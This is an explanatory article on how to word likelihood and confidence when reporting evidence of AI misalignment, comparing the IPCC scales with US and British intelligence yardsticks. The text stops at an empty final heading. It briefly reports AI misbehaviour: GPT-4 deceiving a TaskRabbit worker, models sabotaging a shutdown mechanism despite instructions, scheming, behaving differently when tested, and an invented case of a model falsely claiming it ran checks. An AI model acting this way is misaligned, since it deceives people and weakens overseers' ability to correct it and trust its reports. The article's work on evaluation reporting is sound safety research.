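# Calibrated estimative language for reporting evidence of AI misalignment

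## What a statement about misalignment evidence has to convey

Calibrated estimative language is a set of probability terms, such as "likely" or "almost no chance", each with a published meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses one such set to report its findings, and US intelligence agencies use another. AI researchers also call a risk "very low" or a danger "weakly plausible", but they have no shared definitions for these terms. This matters most for evidence that an AI model has aims its makers did not intend, because such evidence can usually be interpreted in several ways and companies rely on it when they decide whether to release a model.

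### The basic terms

The program behind a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT, called a model, acquires its behaviour in training rather than from written rules, and its developers cannot fully predict what it will learn. Misalignment means aims or behaviour in a model that its developers did not intend and would reject if they fully understood them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to guide, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. It had learned the wrong goal, without any concealment.

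Scheming also involves secrecy. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) use the usual definition, "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They point out that it covers both capability (whether a model can do this) and propensity (whether it tends to try). A model that misleads people when a tester instructs it to has shown only the capability. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, uses a separate label, "scheming-related", for behaviour that resembles scheming or may be a precursor to it but doesn't meet the definition.

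Deception is harder to define, and this causes much of the difficulty with wording. In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues count as deception any behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, judged only by a system's outputs and effects. Their glossary adds that the behaviour serves some goal. Summerfield and colleagues require that one agent attempt to mislead another. A model that reliably gives the same wrong date only because it learned the date incorrectly could meet the first definition but not the other two.

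Developers publish these findings in system cards and risk reports. A system card is released with a model and describes its tests, behaviour and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that publish them, while Google puts more weight on "model cards". In a risk report, a developer argues how much danger its models pose. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company issues a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release, and covers some models it runs only internally.

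Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it complicates nearly every test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it can cause errors in either direction. A model may behave well because it has detected the test, or behave badly because it has detected that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### One sentence taken apart

System cards contain sentences like this invented one: "We found some signs of deception but consider the risk low." It mixes four separate matters: what the testers observed, what they infer about the model and how probable they think that is, how good their basis for the inference is, and what they think someone should do.

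A statement about misalignment evidence first has to convey what was observed. "Some signs" could mean one odd transcript or a tenth of all the transcripts, and the circumstances matter as much as the count. Summerfield and colleagues recall a famous case from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the model deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit by posing as a blind person who needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. Those who retell the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, since the model could not. The count itself also depends on how the answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one fixed set of model answers under different settings. The share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model judged them and whether a score exactly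 on the cut-off counted.

The inference is a longer step than the word "deception" suggests. Gupta and colleagues list four processes that can produce the same surface behaviour:

- the model follows an instruction that was ambiguous;
- it plays a role or completes a story;
- it applies a habit that training rewarded, such as finishing the task whatever happens;
- it has a genuine internal goal.

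In one study, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which was first interpreted as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and an incentive to complete the task. Of these explanations, only self-preservation would make the behaviour scheming, and then only if the model also hid that goal.

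Role-play is especially hard to rule out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) examines MASK, a set of test prompts that other researchers use to measure deception. When models had to guess who wrote those prompts, they very often named an AI researcher, which they seldom did for prompts from real use. A model that treats the scene as fiction may make false statements without intending to mislead anyone. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers another possible explanation, that a model may act out misalignment in response to what AI researchers seem to expect of it. Neither possibility rules out hidden goals, so an author who writes "deception" should state which explanation they favour and how probable they think it is.

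The word "low" is also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A low risk could therefore mean that the model probably has no hidden aim, that it may well have one but is too weak to do damage, or that it may well have one but the company's monitoring would catch it. Evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for the others.

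A statement also has to convey the basis for the judgment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded little besides this in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They took 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception, and assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", and they explained more than once that the phrase grades the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The explanation is necessary because "weakly plausible" sounds like "improbable" in ordinary English.

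A recommendation is another kind of statement, since it depends on costs and benefits as well as on facts. Readers usually take "We consider the risk low" as a recommendation to carry on, though it doesn't contain one. In April 2026 Anthropic called the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model "very low" and, in the next sentence, wrote that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Both statements can be true, but a reader who took the first as advice would not have expected the second. Under Anthropic's policy, factual information and risk analysis go under separate headings, which helps, but the decision on whether benefits justify the risks goes under risk analysis.

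With all four parts written out, the invented sentence might become this, with equally invented figures:

> In 12 of 400 simulated office tasks, the model told its supervisor that it had run a check when it had not. The model is unlikely (10–20%) to have done this to pursue a hidden aim; a habit of reporting tasks as finished explains most of the transcripts. We have low confidence in this judgment because one team ran all the tests and the model often remarked that it was in a test. The model should not act without human review until a second team has repeated the tests.

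The longer version may still be wrong, but a critic can now accept the figure of 12 in 400 and dispute the word "unlikely", or accept both and think the recommendation is too weak.

### Likelihood and confidence

The second and third parts of the split correspond to two measures that people easily confuse. Likelihood is how probable it is that a stated proposition is true or that an event will happen. Confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is: how much evidence there is, of what quality, and how far it agrees. Two lines show that one can change while the other stays put:

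- Model A is very unlikely to be scheming (high confidence: four independent teams ran different tests, and the results agree).
- Model B is very unlikely to be scheming (low confidence: one team ran one test, and the model recognised it).

The likelihood can also change while confidence stays the same. If all four teams had found Model A concealing its actions in ways that no simpler explanation fitted, "very unlikely" would become "likely", and confidence would remain high.

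Some of the difference is statistical. One tester might find a false report in 1 of 20 conversations, and another in 50 of 1,000. Both would estimate a 5% chance of a false report in the next conversation. But the standard 95% interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.1% to 25% for the first tester and from about 3.7% to 6.5% for the second. Only the second result is precise enough to support a decision that depends on whether the rate is above 10%.

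Confidence depends on more than sample size. A thousand runs of a test that the model detects as a test will give a narrow interval around a number that may have little to do with its behaviour in real use. A statistical interval therefore doesn't measure *confidence* in the sense that matters here. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which covers the structured arguments developers use to try to show that a system is acceptably safe, recommends a display with separate entries for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a quantified level of confidence.

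### Two senses of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" also has two meanings. Calibrated language consists of terms with published definitions, so that author and reader attach the same meaning to "unlikely". A forecaster or author is calibrated if, of all the statements they give probability *p*, a share close to *p* turn out to be true. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard illustration, using an AI model's own predictions, which should be correct about 90% of the time when the model assigns them 90% confidence.

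A document can state its probabilities clearly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a company defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%, prints the definition in every report, and applies the phrase to 50 claims, 15 of which turn out to be true. Readers know what the company means, but it is badly calibrated because 30% of its "very unlikely" claims came true. Conversely, a forecaster's private estimates of 70% may come true seven times in ten, but if the forecaster writes "a real possibility" each time, readers have to guess the number. A published glossary fixes only the unclear wording. Detecting poor calibration requires a record of outcomes, and whether a model really had a hidden aim may never become clear enough to record.

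### Who reads these statements

Under Anthropic's policy, each risk report has several audiences. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide on any deployment that follows from it. The board and at least 200 employees also receive it. The public gets a redacted version, and in certain cases outside reviewers comment on the report's reasoning.

Regulators, by contrast, must decide when to act. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that call for assessment, and Uuk and colleagues address their advice to the EU's AI Office and to national safety institutes. Such bodies face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

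Journalists need headlines, and a small change of wording can give them one. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported a rising danger partly because the wording had moved from "very low" to "low". Other researchers can also overstate results, though this risk is less obvious. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study of simulated insider trading that was presented as a single example, an "existence proof" with no bearing on how often models deceive. They warn that such caveats do not stop later writers from citing preliminary results as firmer evidence than they are.

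These readers can draw opposite conclusions from an ambiguous finding because each fills the gaps with what they already believed. Someone worried about scheming reads "signs of deception" as intent and "low" as corporate optimism about a model that may have been behaving well only because it was being tested. A sceptic reads the signs as role-play that the testers prompted, and "low" as confirmation of their own view. The invented sentence is consistent with both readings. A clean result would not settle the matter either, since a model without hidden aims would pass the test, and so might a model with hidden aims that recognised the test.

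Careful readers can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they started with different priors. Suppose a transcript is three times as probable if the model is scheming as it is if the model is not. Bayes' rule multiplies a reader's prior odds of scheming by three, so a reader who began at 2% should move to about 6%, and one who began at 50% should move to 75%. The first will still write "unlikely" and the second "likely", though they agree on how strongly the transcript supports scheming. When the author doesn't state this factor, readers supply their own, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the new evidence or about their priors.

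In the 2024 AI Alignment Forum post *AIS terminology proposal*, Egg Syntax asked AI safety researchers to adopt the IPCC's probability terms, mainly to help lay readers who are confused in good faith. Egg Syntax also acknowledged that a numerical range is often better. A fuller proposal draws on the intelligence agencies as well. Authors who report evidence of misalignment should use words for likelihood and confidence only with fixed, published meanings. They should also state what the evidence supports separately from what anyone should do about it.

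There are three main positions on how to express the strength of the evidence. One is to use defined words, and another is to use plain numbers, which need no glossary. The third is that the evidence is too thin and too open to interpretation to support any single probability, in words or in figures.

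## How the climate panel grades likelihood and confidence

The IPCC does little research of its own. Its volunteer authors assess the published literature and grade how well it supports their main findings. *Uncertainty* (2022), a short history of the panel's grading terms, traces the practice to the first report in 1990, when only the physical scientists graded their claims. By the fourth report, in 2007, all three working groups (physical science, impacts and ways to limit warming) graded their claims, but each could choose its own approach. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel and recommended a common standard.

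The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) then gave all three groups the same terms and a procedure for choosing among them. The Sixth Assessment Report, whose first volume appeared in 2021, kept both.

### From evidence to confidence

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding and the agreement about it. They rate the evidence "limited", "medium" or "robust" according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good evidence support the same finding. They rate the agreement "low", "medium" or "high", depending on whether the finding is well established among scientists or still competes with other explanations.

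They can then combine the two ratings into one level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but there is no fixed conversion, and two teams may give the same pair of ratings different levels. The rule for when to take this step has three parts:

- With robust evidence and high agreement, authors give a confidence level or a probability.
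- With robust evidence or high agreement but not both, they give a confidence level or a probability if they can, and otherwise print the two ratings themselves, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement".
- With limited evidence and low agreement, they print only the two ratings.

Three of the nine possible pairs, including "medium evidence, medium agreement", fit none of these cases, so authors have to use their own judgment there.

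Mastrandrea and colleagues add that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". This was a change from the fourth report, in which "high confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10. Chen, Rojas and colleagues explain in *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the 2021 volume, that low confidence in a finding doesn't necessarily imply high confidence in its opposite. Authors should use "low" and "very low" confidence only for matters of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting such findings.

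### When authors may add a likelihood

Likelihood is the panel's scale for probabilities. To use it, authors need a quantitative basis, which may be a statistical analysis, a set of model runs or a survey of expert judgment. They also normally need high or very high confidence in the finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues turn this into a ladder, on which authors say more as they know more:

| What the authors can establish | What they report |
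|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or not open to measurement | Evidence and agreement ratings, with no confidence level |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence only |
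| A probability for an event or outcome | A likelihood term, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

Many claims about a model's hidden aims would currently belong in the top row, because testers observe behaviour and have to infer the aim.

When a likelihood term stands alone, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high. Authors who have less confidence must say so. For example, Chen and colleagues estimate that the world warmed by about 0.1°C between around 1750 and 1850–1900, with a "likely" range of –0.1°C to +0.3°C and "medium confidence".

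The scale has seven standard terms and three extra ones, marked here with an asterisk, for use where they fit better. The middle term, "about as likely as not", covers 33–66%. Most of the others form pairs, one for probable outcomes and one for improbable outcomes:

| Probable outcome | Range | Improbable outcome | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
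| Extremely likely* | 95–100% | Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| More likely than not* | >50–100% | (no matching term) | |

Most of these ranges are nested. An event with a 95% chance is "very likely", but it is also "likely" and "more likely than not". "Likely" therefore means anything from 66% to 100%, though a reader may reasonably take it to mean 66–90%, assuming that authors who could have defended "very likely" would have written it. The difference can matter a great deal, because the chance that the event fails to happen falls from 34% at a probability of 66% to 1% at 99%.

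Because the ranges are nested, authors can also use a weaker term than their evidence supports without being wrong. If 98 of every 100 "likely" findings proved true, all of them would still fit the definition, but readers would have learned much less than the authors knew. Nesting also means that authors can sometimes describe one result in two ways. Chen and colleagues point out that a team might have high confidence that something is very likely and very high confidence that it is likely. The team then has to choose the statement that gives the more balanced picture.

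Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95%, to any of these words when the information allows. They also rule out using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. In that case, authors should use the evidence and agreement ratings instead.

### The traceable account

Readers can't tell from a rating alone how the authors reached it. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore require the text of each chapter to include a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind every key finding. In it, the authors may also explain what standard of evidence they applied, how they reconciled conflicting results and which assumptions the finding depends on. If one finding is conditional on another, they should grade the two separately.

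Most people read only the summary, so the account has to hold up when heavily shortened. In the 2021 volume, the IPCC put section numbers in curly brackets after summary statements and called this the "line of sight" to the underlying chapters. In their chapter's executive summary, for example, Chen and colleagues grade the match between past projections and later temperatures as "limited evidence, high agreement" and refer the reader to sections 1.3.1 to 1.3.6.

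Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They also recommend stating a risk both ways, such as a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, because people react differently to the two.

### One finding, step by step

In the Sixth Assessment Report the authors estimated that humans had *likely* caused between 0.8°C and 1.3°C of warming by 2010–2019, compared with 1850–1900. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, sets out the three studies behind this estimate:

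| Study | Human-caused warming, 5–95% range |
|---|---|
| Ribes and colleagues (2021) | 0.89–1.17°C |
| Gillett and colleagues (2021) | 0.92–1.30°C |
| Haustein and colleagues (2017) | 0.94–1.22°C |

The evidence comes from several studies that use different statistical methods, and the agreement between them is good, since all three ranges include 0.94°C to 1.17°C. A strict assessor might hesitate to call the lines of evidence independent, because Ribes and Gillett each worked on both of the 2021 studies. The finding carries no confidence term, which under the panel's rule means that confidence was high or very high.

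The range is the narrowest one, in tenths of a degree, that contains all three results. It starts at 0.8 because the lowest result is 0.89, and it ends at 1.3 because the highest is exactly 1.3.

The last step was to choose the likelihood term. Each study gave a range with 90% coverage, which corresponds to "very likely", but the panel wrote "likely". In its previous report, the panel explained that it had lowered the term for a similar finding "to account for residual sources of uncertainty" that the studies had not captured. For example, scientists must estimate the effect of greenhouse gases with climate models, and they cannot allow perfectly for the models' errors. The studies implied a chance of about 10% that the true value lay outside the range, whereas "likely" allows up to 34%. Readers cannot work this out from the sentence in the summary, which mentions neither the three studies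 nor the change of term.

### What "likely" measures

The same example combines intervals that mean different things. Gillett and colleagues used classical statistics, in which a 90% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated uses. Ribes and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior distribution on the data, so a 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given that prior and data. Statisticians consider it a mistake to treat one kind of interval as the other, but the panel pooled them and called the result "likely".

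Dethier concludes that the panel's likelihoods are scores between 0 and 1, rather than frequencies or degrees of belief. Each score rates how compatible a claim is with the evidence, according to whichever method the panel's authors think best. On this reading, confidence expresses how much the authors trust that method. Because likelihood and confidence describe different things, confidence can sensibly be non-probabilistic even when it appears beside a probability.

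A government can't tell from a compatibility score of 0.9 how often such claims turn out wrong, and it can't simply multiply the score by the cost of a flood. Dethier accepts this limitation, arguing that the underlying studies are too idealised to give true probabilities anyway. That seems right for climate models, but it does little to help a reader who has to make a decision and will treat "likely" as a probability regardless.

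The guidance also does not settle how confidence differs from likelihood. Mastrandrea and colleagues define confidence as confidence "in the validity of a finding", which for many Bayesians is the same as the probability that the finding is valid. A similar ambiguity would arise if a developer called hidden aims in a model "unlikely", since the word could refer to a share of test runs or to the developer's belief about the model.

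Authors also have two ways to express doubt about a study. They can lower the likelihood term, as they did for human-caused warming, or keep the term and attach a lower confidence level. Dethier proposes that they lower the likelihood when they are fairly sure that correcting the study's flaw would weaken the finding, and lower the confidence when they can't tell which way the correction would go. This rule is sensible and easy to apply, but it is Dethier's, not the panel's, and practice varies.

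### How the authors use the terms

In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to the experts who do the grading, the contributors to the sixth assessment and its special reports (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). 346 people opened it, though many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 87% were familiar with the guidance and 81% followed it always or very frequently. The figures were 64% and 53% for social scientists, and 64% and 50% for engineers. The gap is plausible, but its size is uncertain because only 16 physical scientists answered.

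The researchers then showed the experts seven pairs of evidence and agreement ratings and asked what confidence level each pair deserved. Confidence rose with both ratings, and somewhat more with evidence. When both ratings are low, the guidance calls for reporting them without a confidence level, but only 12% of the experts declined to give one. The question may have encouraged them to answer, but the result suggests that many authors assign a confidence level every time.

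The experts also translated likelihood terms into probability ranges. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the official range:

| Phrase | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This test is strict, since someone who took "likely" to mean 60–80% would fail it. The drop at medium confidence is more revealing, because experts gave wider ranges there and moved both ends towards 50%. They were letting confidence change the probability, which the official definitions don't provide for. In other surveys, members of the public have also taken the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended.

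Several experts objected to the scales themselves. One refused to use the confidence levels because evidence and agreement could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement". Another asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

Janzwood's 2020 study of three special reports, which Kause and colleagues draw on, helps explain the confusion. In interviews, some authors treated "very likely" and "very high confidence" as roughly interchangeable, using the first for quantitative evidence and the second for qualitative evidence. Most saw a likelihood as the output of a particular analysis and confidence as a separate judgment of its worth. Usage also differed between chapters. In the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms, and 42% of the report's authors with a background in the physical-science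 working group had worked on it. Interviewees also blamed time pressure, and some teams added the graded terms only after they had written the text.

Low-certainty findings were fairly common in the chapters Janzwood examined but nearly disappeared from the summaries for policymakers, because space is short and authors expected governments to ask why they were reporting something they had little confidence in. Someone who read only the summary would therefore think the science was more settled than it appears in the chapters.

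Other critics think the panel sounds too unsure. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) describes a count of the terms in the fifth report. Confidence was medium on average, and the categories of greatest certainty, at the top and bottom of the scales, always made up less than 8%. However, Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state overwhelmingly supported findings as plain facts, without a term. A count of terms misses those findings, so it makes the panel look less certain than it is.

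The grading system also has no way to mark "deep uncertainty", where experts don't know or can't agree on which model is right, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe the use of "storylines" instead, which are accounts of how an improbable but very damaging event might unfold.

### Revision, and the conditions the system needs

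Critics have proposed simpler schemes. Mach and colleagues (2017) found that the shared framework had made findings easier to compare across working groups, but suggested replacing the confidence scale with five levels of scientific understanding. The panel kept the same terms for its sixth report, partly for consistency with the fifth.

It is not entirely clear whether the Seventh Assessment Report will use them too. The IPCC does not appear to have issued revised guidance. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft on physical science for 10 August to 2 October 2026, so new terms would now mean regrading findings already drafted.

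Despite its flaws, the system works tolerably well because climate science has a very large literature and the panel has many people to grade it. Several groups often study the same quantity, and an agreement rating would mean little without multiple studies to compare. For the seventh report, the IPCC appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries. They work in separate chapter teams, and other experts can compare the teams' judgments.

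The panel's grading also relies on review by outside experts and governments, who comment on successive drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary sentence by sentence. At the 2021 session, according to *Uncertainty*, Germany's delegates asked why the faster warming of land than of ocean was called "virtually certain" rather than a fact. The authors answered that natural variability could hide it for a time. Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to "unequivocally" and repeatedly challenged statements without calibrated terms or numbers, which slowed the meeting. Such scrutiny catches careless wording, but delegates can also use it to obstruct, and it gives authors a reason to leave out findings that would be hard to defend.

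Research on misalignment has much less of this support. The studies that Uuk and colleagues graded were few and covered several properties of AI systems, and developers write the risk reports on their own models. A developer could adopt the panel's likelihood table immediately, but the developer's agreement ratings would often rest on the work of one or two teams. A warning sign that only one team had found would at first be rated "limited evidence", however serious it was.

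## How intelligence agencies word their estimates

Intelligence analysts rarely have a published literature like the one the IPCC relies on. Their evidence is often thin and secret, and the people they study may be trying to mislead them. In these respects, their work resembles the search for hidden aims in AI models more than the IPCC's does. They also began arguing about probability words long before the IPCC existed.

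### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment for senior policymakers, which concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the text, recalled the reaction in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for a classified CIA journal. A State Department official asked him what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of an attack. This was his office's 29th estimate, and he wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing only on wording.

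Kent used an aerial photograph to show where such words are needed. The photograph shows a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to fact. Calling the airfield military is a judgment, and the parked aircraft make it perhaps 90% certain. Whether the other country will lengthen the runway may be unknowable, because its leaders may not have decided. Claims about an AI model divide in much the same way. The content of a test transcript is close to fact, the aim behind the model's behaviour is a judgment, and what the model will do next year may be unknowable.

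With Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, Kent tried to attach odds to 11 common phrases. The distinctions were too fine for the evidence, so they started again from the numbers and kept five bands:

| Term | Probability | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
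| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

Even this short table has gaps and inconsistencies. It has no term for a 15% chance, and although Kent listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", he told readers that "unlikely" meant about 25%. He also listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", then noticed that "we believe it likely" would strictly mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. He ruled that only "likely" should count in that phrase.

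Kent reserved "possible" for important matters that were neither certain nor impossible and to which nobody could assign odds. Analysts were to use it without modifiers, never as "distinctly possible" or "just possible", so that it would alert readers to plan for the contingency. Policymakers disliked being told that something could not be estimated. They would threaten to ask people who knew less, and the analysts usually gave in. In one case, analysts had to estimate how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist, and they printed a red warning across the tables not to use them without the caveats.

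Some colleagues resisted the whole scheme, and Kent disparagingly called them the "poets". One of them thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. The poets also liked phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds when the evidence cannot support "probably". Kent regarded such phrases as fudging, but he conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully an author had chosen it. The objection about readers has lasted better than the one about bogus precision, since a band 24 points wide implies little precision but is no use to a reader who has never seen the table.

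The people who agreed with Kent were not consistent either. When photo interpreters wrote "probable", they meant roughly what Kent meant by "almost certain". Wark's companion survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. Kent gave up hope of printing his chart in every estimate, and according to an editors' note on a later reprint of his work, his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

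### From the Iraq estimate to a directive

In October 2002 the agencies produced an estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded the following year but did not find the weapons. A National Intelligence University paper, released in 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists this estimate among several from the period that gave confidence levels without explaining them. Definitions would have given readers a reason to ask what the confidence was based on, though they would not have corrected the faulty analysis.

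Explicit confidence levels were still fairly unusual then. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency had tried percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, but ended the trial. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq estimate, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act requires reviewers to check whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes how this led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for all US intelligence analysis.

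The 2007 version told analysts to give their level of confidence and explain its basis, but it didn't define the levels. The 2015 revision, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), added a scale of seven probability bands with two sets of terms. Analysts should keep to one set, or else print a disclaimer that both express the same probabilities. The British scale, described below, also has seven bands:

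| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | >0–5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–<50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
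| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–<100% |

Unlike the climate panel's ranges, the US bands don't nest. An analyst who thinks an event is 97% probable can't call it just "likely", so each term is more informative. But the two systems define the same words differently. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the US scale but only "unlikely" on the IPCC scale, and a 60% chance is "likely" on the US scale but too low to be "likely" on the IPCC scale. A developer who writes "likely" in a system card would have to say which scale they are using.

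The US scale also has no terms for probabilities below 1% or above 99%. That seems reasonable for foreign politics, where few analysts could defend such extreme figures, but it suits AI risk less well. If the harm would be catastrophic, a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance may call for quite different precautions, and neither the US nor the British scale has separate words for them.

ODNI also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. IPCC authors routinely do this, as in "likely (medium confidence)". The invented finding about 400 simulated office tasks already follows the US rule, because its confidence level is in a separate sentence.

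### The standards around the scale

The seven bands take up a few lines of the directive. Much of the rest consists of nine "tradecraft standards", several of which would improve a misalignment report even if it used no probability terms.

One rule is that analysts must separate the information they have from their assumptions and judgments, and must state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy. An author who writes only that the suspect drove "evasively" has already interpreted the evidence. The facts are that the suspect went through stop lights, drove the wrong way up a one-way street and pulled over. "The model lied about its tests" is also an interpretation given in place of the facts.

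Analysts must also assess other explanations of the evidence, especially when the uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have serious effects. They should name indicators, which are observations that would make one explanation more or less likely. If a model ignored an instruction to allow its own shutdown, one indicator would be whether it still does so when the instruction is unambiguous.

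When a judgment changes, ODNI expects analysts to explain the new information or reasoning behind the change, and to draw attention to significant disagreements between agencies. Under this standard, a developer that moved its risk rating from "very low" to "low" would have to explain whether the model, the tests or the authors' reasoning had changed. Analysts also must not avoid a difficult judgment merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. The climate panel has no such rule, which may partly explain why low-certainty findings tend to drop out of its summaries.

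ODNI has since made two technical amendments to the directive, neither of which changed the probability terms. One, signed in 2022, strengthened the independence of the official who hears complaints about biased or politicised analysis. The other requires annual training in the standards. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps a list of directives that includes 2025 amendments to other directives but no replacement for this one.

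### The British yardstick

Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who leads the profession across government, publishes the British scale as a "probability yardstick". According to the College of Policing, Defence Intelligence developed it before the rest of the government's intelligence community adopted it. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says analysts use words because numbers would look too precise, since most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. The yardstick should also stop analysts from writing sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which hint at a judgment without making one.

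The most obvious difference between the British and US scales is that the British one has gaps between its bands. On the US scale, a 20% chance sits on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so two analysts who agree on the figure could disagree on the word. On the British scale, 20% is "highly unlikely" and the next band starts at about 25%. Omitting the values in between does little harm, because few people can tell a 20% chance from a 23% chance. The gap in the middle is more awkward because "realistic possibility" stops short of 50% and "likely" begins at about 55%, which leaves no term for an even chance.

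"Realistic possibility" is also the sort of phrase Kent wanted to ban, a "possibility" with an adjective in front of it. The table defines it, but a reader without the table could take it to mean anything from a remote danger to a probable one.

Analysts rate their confidence on a separate scale of high, moderate and low. PHIA sets out three criteria for the rating: the information behind the judgment, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. The third would matter a good deal for AI, because excellent evidence about one version of a model might still justify only modest confidence in a judgment about the next. With each rating, analysts also state where the remaining uncertainty lies and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

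### What went wrong in use

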